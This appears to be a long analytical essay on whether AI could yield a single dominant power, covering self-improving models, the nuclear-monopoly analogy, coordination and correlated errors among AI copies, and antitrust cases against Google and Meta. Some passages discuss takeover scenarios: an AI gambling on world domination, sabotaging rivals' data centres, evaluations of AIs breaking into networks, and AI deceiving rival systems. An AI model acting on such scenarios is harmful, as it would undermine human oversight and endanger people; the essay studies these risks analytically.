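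Google's leaders sounded more confident. In the same week, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no figures (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升*).

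Kavukcuoglu may know something that the October report came too early to show, since Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by the time he spoke. But he was also promoting a product. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it gives numbers and because a company has little commercial reason to play down its own progress. Even if he is right, AI's contribution to each new model has not necessarily made the growth rate rise with every generation, as *p* above 1 requires. That could change soon. For an October study, the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

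### Models kept back from release

Comparisons of released models may understate the leaders' advantage because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used a model internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had released Kimi as soon as it was ready, the true lag in December would have been about five months.

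Developers sometimes hold models back from the public. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, it gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity partners, The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported. Google opened it to the public about two weeks later. In April, Anthropic had given a small group of large firms Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study of 13 of these firms. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 per cent more when compared with 26 large firms from elsewhere. Early access was clearly valuable, but these firms used it to repair software, and it made none of them dominant.

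Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that restricting such models could no longer keep their abilities from hostile users. A later test by the evaluation company Vals partly supports this. Mediafax reports that Vals had AIs break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent at a fraction of the cost. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. The restricted model's advantage was therefore larger on the harder task, and an attack on a rival's AI programme would be harder still.

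All these developers wanted customers eventually. A more dangerous developer would keep its best model private permanently and use it only for research. Rivals could not distil a model they had no access to, and outsiders could not measure the lead. The developer would also give up the revenue that pays for the next data centre, and would need a government or a very patient investor to replace it.

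### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made, and it also had the world's largest economy. If a technological lead tends to produce a singleton, one might have expected this lead to do so.

America never gained that kind of control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman answered with an airlift.

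Members of KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its early lead in nuclear weapons to dominate the world. One thought it could have destroyed Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while its enemy was reeling. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The second view is more convincing for the first two or three years, because America had at most a few dozen bombs in the middle of 1947 and its bombers would have had to get through Soviet defences. By 1949 it had many more bombs, so the lead may have become decisive shortly before it ended.

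Americans also had reasons not to try. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. But an attack would have killed millions of people in a country that had been an ally until 1945, for an uncertain result. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less cautious than a human government. An AI that cared only about the expected outcome might accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of ruling the world, a gamble few presidents would take.

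An AI lead could differ from America's nuclear lead in other ways. Bostrom expects an AI lead to grow because AI can help design better AI, whereas nuclear bombs could not help design better bombs. A leader in AI might also be able to sabotage a rival's data centres through their software without killing anyone, which would remove much of the moral and political objections that restrained Truman. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness that urged the United States to stay ahead of China, treated it as settled that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That leaves out the problem of governing a defeated rival, which Truman would still have faced in Russia despite having the better weapon.

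A frontier AI model would also be easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build the reactors and produce the plutonium. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* similarly contrasts nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium, with cyberweapons, which need only a computer. A thief who stole a frontier model's weights could run it the same week, given enough chips. Better security might prevent the theft, but if it failed once, the leader would lose most of its advantage over anyone with a large data centre.

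The leader would also face nuclear-armed opponents, which the United States did not in 1945. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Russia keeps some of its weapons on submarines that are hard to find. To overrule Russia by force, the leader would have to disable nearly all of Russia's nuclear weapons at the first attempt. AI might eventually make submarines easier to track, but the Russian government would have strong reasons to hide them better, keep their controls off any network, and threaten war before the leader was ready.

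## Whether many AIs would act as one

A developer with the best AI in the world would run thousands or millions of copies of it at once, and its rivals would do the same with theirs. These AIs may be able to combine in ways that people can't. If they combined closely enough, they would amount to one system rather than many centres of power.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an economic reason to expect many AIs to act as one. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argued that AIs with the same values could run organisations much larger than any company today. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people routinely do.)

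### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation of why one company doesn't make everything, even though large companies have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. Buying something from another firm costs more than its price, because somebody has to find the seller, bargain, and write and enforce a contract. A firm avoids these transaction costs by giving orders to its own employees, but giving orders has costs too, which rise as the firm grows. Coase thought a firm stops growing when organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

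Many of the internal costs arise because employees have aims of their own. A sales manager may understate next year's prospects to get an easier target, and the firm pays for auditors, bonuses and meetings to limit this. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, in which the principal gives the orders and the agent carries them out.

In 1967 another economist, Oliver Williamson, showed how such losses compound. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and each layer of the firm carries out 90 per cent of what the layer above intended. A firm with a million workers at the bottom has six layers below the chief executive, so it carries out only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of what the chief executive intended. If the workers and managers were AIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, and each layer carried out 99 per cent of what the layer above intended, the firm would carry out 94 per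 cent.

Dai adds that monopolies in different industries could gain by merging. Suppose one company makes all the engines and another makes all the cars. Production costs nothing, and people will buy 100 − *P* cars at a price of *P*. The engine maker earns the most by charging 50 per engine. The car maker then earns the most by charging 75 per car, and they sell 25 cars for a combined profit of 1,875. A merged company would charge 50 per car, sell 50 cars and make 2,500, leaving both its owners and its customers better off. Today such a company might be too unwieldy to be worth creating, but AIs with shared values might run it easily.

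Bostrom had made part of this argument in *Superintelligence*, noting that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe. Dai went further and saw no reason, on efficiency grounds, why copies of one AGI should not control a whole economy. He thought some countries might nationalise their industries, put them under a single AGI and outcompete any country that refused.

### What shared values leave unsolved

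Coase's theory compares the cost of giving orders inside a firm with the cost of dealing with outsiders, and Dai's argument is mainly about the first. AI could also make it cheaper to buy from other firms. An AI agent, meaning an AI that carries out a series of actions for somebody, can compare a thousand suppliers and draft a contract in minutes. If the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of giving orders, firms should shrink, but nobody knows whether it will.

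Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather the knowledge an economy runs on, which exists as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line in support of using many specialised AIs. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it, without needing to know why.

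Dai replies that copies of one AGI could ask each other for information and get honest answers. This would have helped the Soviet Union, where factory managers hid spare capacity from the planners so that next year's targets would be lower. It would help less with knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether people will like a new kind of shoe, which even a planner with honest factories can't know until somebody sells it.

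Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Dai's post that, in his experience of large companies, the trouble was usually that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, and seldom that he wanted something different from his employer. Explaining the plan to everyone might not be worth the effort even if everyone were loyal. Dai suggested letting each division operate almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination is worthwhile. Shah replied that divisions without outside competitors lose the information that comes from seeing which firms fail. Shah eventually agreed that conflicting aims were probably the bigger problem, while Dai expressed some doubt because Robin Hanson had told him that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

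An experiment with AI teams supports Shah's worry about information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. A team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But agents working separately did 70 per cent worse than one agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. The researchers blame a "coordination tax", meaning that agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

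Because the budgets were equal, the experiment understates how well teams would perform for an owner who could buy more computing. But it also shows that even loyal agents need supervision. None of these agents had a reason to cheat, yet errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked the results. Dai's large organisation would therefore still have to check its agents' work.

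Copies may also diverge. They start with the same parameters, but each gets its own instructions and sees its own part of the work. An Anthropic engineer who ran several copies of the company's model, Claude, on one programming project gave them specialised roles. A copy told to cut costs will argue with one told to prevent accidents, much as two departments do, but their owner can end the argument with a new instruction. If copies kept learning for years in different jobs, their values might change too, and that would be harder to reverse. Dai thinks copies could specialise and probably still share their values. Today's models offer little evidence either way, because their parameters mostly stay fixed after release.

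Shah also expected governments to stop any company from growing so large, which is partly a question for competition law. Dai thought that rivalry between countries would weaken such limits, because countries that kept them would fall behind. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody invaded it. This is a good objection, since many badly run economies have survived for decades. Dai answered that inefficient countries would have less and less influence over the world's future. That requires a very large gap in efficiency, however, and the only attempt at a centrally run superpower economy, the Soviet Union's, ended in 1991. Dai himself noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to win, and he called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

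### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, think the picture of AI as one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, *Science*, 2026). They argue that intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. Primates became cleverer as their groups got larger, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe recording grain, for example, did not need to understand the whole economy.

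Their experimental evidence comes from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that this reasoning reads like a conversation among speakers with different views who question and correct one another. Strengthening this conversational quality made the models more accurate on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and the habit grows even when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

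This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it has little bearing on who holds power. Every voice in DeepSeek-R1's internal debate comes from one set of parameters, which one company can retrain. The essay also describes agents that copy themselves, share out a task and recombine the results, which could also describe Dai's giant firm. As Evans and colleagues note, a corporation with thousands of members already acts as a single legal person. Many agents can likewise act as one system, and Bostrom allowed for a singleton made of many minds as early as 1998.

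The network scientist Petter Holme doubts the optimism as well. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as clever, and that the falling returns on scientific research suggest collective intelligence doesn't scale for ever. He would rather people stopped arguing from analogies with human society, because companies will optimise AI agents for their own purposes and the agents may not keep resembling humans.

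In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first emerge from a network of agents, which they call "patchwork AGI", and that this possibility deserves serious attention alongside the usual picture of a single AGI. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The group can produce the report although none of its members could do so alone. They think such networks have an economic advantage, since the largest model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared protocols, which let agents from different companies find and instruct one another, would lower the cost of combining them.

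Tomašev and colleagues argue for this hypothesis and do not test it. A study published six months later gives some reason to doubt the part about specialists. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined 15 models on a mixture of exam-style questions. The best one got 92.3 per cent right. A perfect router, meaning a program that always sent each question to a model that could answer it, would have reached 96.7 per cent. Four real routers captured almost none of that gain, and one of them, itself a language model, sent every question to the same top model. Specialists may do better where they have private data or special tools, which exam questions don't test. But the finding is awkward for Quirke and colleagues, who expect routers to beat large general models. (Several of them work for Martian, a company that makes routers.)

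Even if patchwork AGI arrives, it might not keep power dispersed. Tomašev and colleagues compare such networks to markets, where agents pursue separate aims, but also to corporations, which can have goals that none of their members hold. One warning sign they propose is a stable cluster of agents that exchange far more with each other than with the rest. They also concede Dai's premise that copies of a single model would find it easier to coordinate.

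### Sharks, viruses and rival AIs

Matt Ridley, who writes popular books on evolution, offers a more optimistic reason to expect many AIs to remain separate. "It's not it. It's them," he told a London conference in 2026, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Ridley: We're using the wrong pronouns for AI*, a sympathetic account of the talk. He argues that viruses and great white sharks kill people but haven't taken over the world because they have competitors, and he expects an ecosystem of AI species to hold one another in check in the same way.

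Ecology has less reassuring cases too. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when he put them together one of them died out. The standard equation for the growth of the first species is

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, r₁ is the first one's natural growth rate and K is the number that the habitat can support. The letter *a* stands for how much of the first species' living one member of the second takes up. If the habitat can support equally many of either, both are sure to survive only if *a*, and the matching figure for the other species, are below 1. Each species must hold back its own growth more than its rival's. Sharks and viruses meet this condition easily because they hardly compete. General-purpose AIs sell similar services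 to the same customers and run on the same chips, so they are closer to Gause's two species.

Humans have also come to dominate other species. Together with their livestock, they now make up more than 90 per cent of the world's mammals by weight. *AGIs as collectives* describes humanity's rise from a chimpanzee's point of view. No single human was clever enough to take over, but millions of them shared what they learned and together became far more capable than any individual. The essay suggests that many copies of an AI that pool knowledge in the same way might be best thought of as one AGI. Animals of different species can't pool knowledge like this, which is a large part of why nature stays balanced.

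Ridley's analogy also leaves out the bystanders. Competition between foxes and hawks keeps either from eating all the rabbits, but both still eat rabbits. Rival AIs might likewise prevent any one of them from ruling while still doing people a great deal of harm. Ridley's argument is stronger about the present, when the leading developers are nearly level and none could easily overpower the others.

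### How often AIs err together

Rival AIs can check one another only if they notice different things. Statisticians have a simple way to measure this. If *N* agents make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their answers is as reliable as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.7, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and so are a million.

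In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, bet against each other on questions that people often get wrong. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent one copy achieved alone, and using 40 copies made no difference. The researchers traced much of the copies' similarity to the stage of training that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. In one small model, that stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80.

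Different models share fewer errors than copies of the same model do, but they still share many. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

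| Study | Task | Correlation between copies | Correlation between different models | Most that any number of different models could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging answers | not measured for these models | 0.56 | 1.8 |
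| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | not measured | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so a large crowd of people is equivalent to about three to ten independent forecasters. On these tasks, a crowd of AIs is equivalent to fewer than three independent forecasters.

Some of this agreement may come from bad answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5 per cent of its questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them hardly changed the shared error. Grading mattered more in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions. The correlation was positive under both ways of marking the answers, but it was 0.43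 under one and 0.21 under the other, so no single figure deserves much weight.

Better models seem to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding weaker models therefore brings in new information, though a weak model may be a poor judge of a strong one's work.

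Shared mistakes also make majority voting less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but correct answers were sometimes outvoted. Evans and colleagues propose that governments use their own AIs to audit companies' AIs, much as courts check ministries. Shared mistakes are a problem for this proposal because an auditor with the same blind spots as the AI it audits will miss the worst cases.

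AIs that make the same mistake don't necessarily pursue the same goal. Whether they can coordinate without communicating is more relevant to whether they would act as one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a classic kind of puzzle, in which two players who can't communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win if they match. Random choices match 1% of the time, but people do much better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1 or 100. The researchers gave more than 20 models similar questions that had earlier been put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

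When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed when the task was to match a partner, and people then did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less, and longer reasoning didn't help. The models often defaulted to the first or central option. Much of their coordination therefore seems to come from shared habits, with little sign that they worked out what a partner would choose. Those habits could still matter a great deal in a market where AIs do the buying.

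### A million purchasing agents

Suppose a million small shops each use an AI agent to buy smoke alarms. One of the eight brands on sale has a forged safety certificate, and any given model has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the forgery. On average, 100,000 shops will buy the bad alarm, whoever built or owns the agents. If the agents' errors were independent, the number would almost always be within 1,000 of that average. How much further from the average it could fall depends on what the agents have in common.

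In the simplest arrangement, one developer runs identical copies of an agent for all the shops. If the copies always choose alike, there is a 90 per cent chance that no shop buys the bad alarm and a 10 per cent chance that every shop does. Real copies vary somewhat in their choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock website that offered eight products in each category. Asked for a good fitness watch for a typical person, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. However, some brands of stapler never sold.

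Each shopkeeper decides what to ask for, and the developer's training determines whatever the shopkeeper doesn't specify. One update to Gemini moved sales from some products to others and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. Sellers can also tailor their advertising to a model's preferences. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions, the products gained between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on which model was shopping. If every shop used the same model, a trick that worked on one shop would work on all of them.

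These million copies become one system if the developer uses its power over them, for example to steer every shop to a brand that pays it. Until then, the shops pursue their own aims with advice from the same model. If each shop ran its own downloaded copy of an open-weight model, nobody could steer them all, but the same forgery would still fool every copy.

Now suppose one company owns all the shops and runs half of them on one developer's model and half on another's. The chance that both models accept the forgery is p² + ρp(1 − p), where *p* is each model's chance of error and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If *p* is 10 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent when the errors are independent and 6 per cent when ρ is 0.56, the figure from Hossain and colleagues. At that correlation, the second model cuts the risk of total failure by only about 40 per cent. A foolish order from head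 office or a bankruptcy would hit every shop, whichever model it used. The shops still form one system, because the company sets the aims and can overrule any agent. This system may cost more to run than Dai's ideal firm, since models with different training may not share values and the company would have to monitor them.

A common protocol can connect agents that have different developers and owners. Each owner still decides what to buy, but whoever writes the protocol decides what agents can tell each other and how they check a certificate. A flaw in that check would let a forged certificate past every agent at once. False reports could also spread between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted an error in the first agent of a team and counted how many others adopted it. An agent was more likely to accept the error if it came from several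 neighbours. For example, if each message independently had a 20 per cent chance of convincing an agent, five messages would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

Whether these shops form one system depends on how much the protocol controls. If it only carries orders and payments, the shops remain as independent as people who use email. But suppose it also includes a list of approved suppliers, and suppliers refuse to deal with any shop that leaves. Whoever edits the list then chooses the smoke alarms for a million shops without owning any of them. This is close to Bostrom's example of a moral code that spreads because staying outside it is too great a disadvantage. Kelly's swarm of small AIs could end up the same way.

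Finally, the agents might be independently built models with independent owners and no common rules beyond ordinary law. They would not be one system, because each shopkeeper decides alone and nobody can give all the agents an order. But their choices would still be less varied than one would expect from a million owners. In a simulation, Kim, Garg and colleagues had up to 20 employers screen job applicants, each with a language model chosen at random, and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers' decisions had been independent and 75 per cent if all had used the same model. Similarly, a small maker of good smoke alarms could lose much of its market because many shopkeepers' agents rejected its product, even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

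Ridley's hope depends on this last arrangement, because rivals with separate owners have a reason to expose one another. To do that, they would also need to notice what the others were doing. On the evidence so far, an AI that had learned to deceive one of its leading rivals would have a good chance of deceiving the others too.

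## What competition law can and cannot stop

In the discussion of Dai's post, Shah doubted that one AI-run company could take over an economy. His reason was that institutions, by which he meant governments and antitrust law in particular, already keep companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason for that to change. Another commenter asked why those institutions would hold up in a world of powerful AI. The commenter roughly guessed that the US government acts about ten years after a technology appears, and that its first attempts are usually confused. A company might gain unprecedented power in two or three years, and could capture its regulators or make them irrelevant before officials settled on a response. Shah said he would bet against this, partly because the stakes were higher than with earlier technologies, but he found it plausible enough to qualify his claim.

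### What the law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation in the United States. The government has to define a market, meaning a set of products that buyers treat as substitutes, and show that the company has monopoly power in it. It then has to prove that the company engaged in exclusionary conduct, without which a monopoly is legal. The company can respond that the conduct benefited customers.

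The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts how the search case against Google followed these steps. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had monopoly power over general search and the text advertisements beside it, but not over search advertising as a whole. The exclusionary conduct was signing contracts that made Google the default search engine in browsers and on phones. These contracts kept rivals from reaching a large share of users, whose queries they needed to improve their search engines. Mehta rejected Google's claims that customers benefited. He did not have to decide whether Google meant to harm competition, because intent is not part of the offence.

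Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position. EU courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent, whereas American courts usually require a share closer to 70. More kinds of conduct are also abuses under EU law, including unfairly high prices, which American law does not prohibit. European regulators can more easily object when a dominant company cuts off a rival.

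Merger control applies before any harm has happened. In the United States, companies must report most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million and wait while officials examine them. To block a deal, the government needs only to convince a court that the deal may substantially lessen competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Google's search engine and Meta's WhatsApp. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a competitor's, even if no one can prove that doing so harms competition. This avoids years of argument about markets and power, but the rules cover only the services and conduct on the Act's list, which legislators wrote before ChatGPT appeared.

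### Winning with a better model

Suppose a laboratory finds a new training method that makes its model far better at legal work than any other. Law firms switch to it. Within two years the laboratory has 95 per cent of the market, its rivals close, and it doubles its prices.

A laboratory that gains monopoly power without shutting out rivals has committed no offence under American law. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolisation from growth through a superior product. In 2004 it added that charging monopoly prices is lawful, since the hope of such profits encourages companies to take risks. A European regulator could challenge the prices as unfair, though such cases are rare. The laboratory would be in legal trouble if it had paid cloud companies to turn its rivals away, or had tried to buy its closest rival.

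Google's appeal rests on this rule. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports Google's claim that Apple chose Google's search engine because it was the best, and that Apple remained free to promote others.

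The rule makes sense for ordinary products, because punishing companies for success would discourage them from making good ones. But it also means that a developer whose AI keeps building better AI, as Bostrom imagined, could gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking antitrust law.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A company can also shut rivals out while continuing to sell to them. Many AI applications run on somebody else's model. The programming tool Cursor, for example, has relied on Anthropic's models, while Anthropic sells a competing tool called Claude Code. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when such a supplier would gain by giving its rivals worse service. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.)

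In an invented example, a supplier earns $5 a month for each of the 10,000 people who use a rival's tool, and $20 for each person who uses its own. It slows down the rival's service, and 3,000 people leave, half of them for the supplier's tool. The supplier gains 1,500 × $20 = $30,000 a month and loses 3,000 × $5 = $15,000, a net gain of $15,000. But the rival might move to another company's model, which would cost the supplier the full $50,000 a month it earns from the rival's users. Slowing the service therefore pays only if the chance of the rival moving is below about 23 per cent.

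In Besanson's model, an application's quality is α*q* + (1 − α)*e*, where *q* is the quality of service its developer gets from the supplier, *e* is the developer's own effort and α is the weight of the first. The supplier serves its own application better than a rival's if

α*ms*₀[(1 − *s*₀) + *s*] > *p*ρη/*q*.

The left side is the gain from attracting users. It depends on the supplier's profit per user (*m*), its application's market share (*s*₀) and each rival's share (*s*). The right side is the revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access (*p*), the chance that a rival stays (ρ) and how strongly that chance depends on the service the rival gets (η). Rivals are therefore in most danger when the supplier's own product is very profitable and they have no other supplier to switch to.

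Besanson applies the formula to real companies and, on a scale from 0 to 1, puts the gap between the service a company gives itself and the service it gives rivals at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These numbers don't follow from the model. With Besanson's settings, the service Google gives itself is α*ms*₀(1 − *s*₀). Since α is 0.8 and *m* is 0.4, this cannot exceed 0.08 at any market share, and the gap cannot be larger than the service itself. Besanson presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates, but a regulator shouldn't use them even to decide whom to investigate first. The inequality is more useful because an investigator can use it to work out what to measure.

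Besides slowing a rival's service, a developer can have its assistant quietly favour the developer's own tools when it chooses tools for users. A developer can also keep its best model from competitors, who can't close the gap by running the older model more efficiently. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Besanson finds signs of a genuine safety purpose, because Anthropic published its reasons, gave access to direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had safeguards.

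Besanson proposes that auditors send identical requests through a company's own application and through the API it sells to others, and compare the results over several months. In April there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. About 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses and developers, so it had a lot to lose by treating them badly.

Suppliers sometimes choose to withdraw. OpenAI announced that its models would not be available in Cursor from November 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

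American law rarely requires a company to help a competitor. In the search case, several states complained that Google's tool for managing advertisements offered features for Google's own advertising service that it didn't offer for Microsoft's. Mehta ruled that Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft, and that the states had also not shown harm to competition. An AI supplier that gave its rivals slower service could make a similar defence.

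### Meta and the rival chatbots

The outcome was different under European law in a dispute over WhatsApp. Until January 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, let other companies' AI assistants, including ChatGPT and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke, chat with users. Meta then banned every assistant except its own, as explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Teresa Ribera is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive.

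The Commission had opened an investigation in December, two months after Meta announced the policy. In March Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered high enough to amount to the same ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion based on its 2025 figures.

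This was an interim measure, an order that the Commission can make before it has proved its case. The Commission has to show an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. It had used the power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera said that regulators had sometimes acted too slowly in earlier digital markets, and that this market might already have tipped towards one company by the end of a normal investigation.

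Meta had previously allowed rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, which helped the Commission. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a dominant company that has never shared something usually has to share it only if competitors can't manage without it, but that withdrawing existing access is easier to challenge. The Digital Markets Act did not help, even though Meta is a gatekeeper under it, because the Act requires WhatsApp to open up to other messaging services but has no equivalent rule for AI assistants.

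Meta replied that people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and elsewhere, and that WhatsApp is not a key channel for them (AFP, *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*, February). *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that after the order, Meta complained that OpenAI would get free use of a service that many European companies pay for. Meta's first point is convincing for ChatGPT, which would have had hundreds of millions of users without WhatsApp. It is weaker for small newcomers whose assistants work mainly through messages, the companies the Commission said it most wanted to protect.

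The order worked, at least at first. t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp in July. Meta said it would appeal, and one precedent is discouraging for the Commission. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but a court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

### Six years of the Google case

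The American case took much longer. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The trial ran from September to November 2023, and Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. He heard evidence about remedies the following spring, ruled on them on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December.

The judgment in *United States v. Google* lasts six years. Contracts that make Google the default search engine must end after one year, so that rivals can bid again, and a phone maker can choose Google for one device without choosing it for all of them. For five years, competitors can show their users Google's search results while they build their own search engines. Google does not have to reveal its algorithms or its trained models, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

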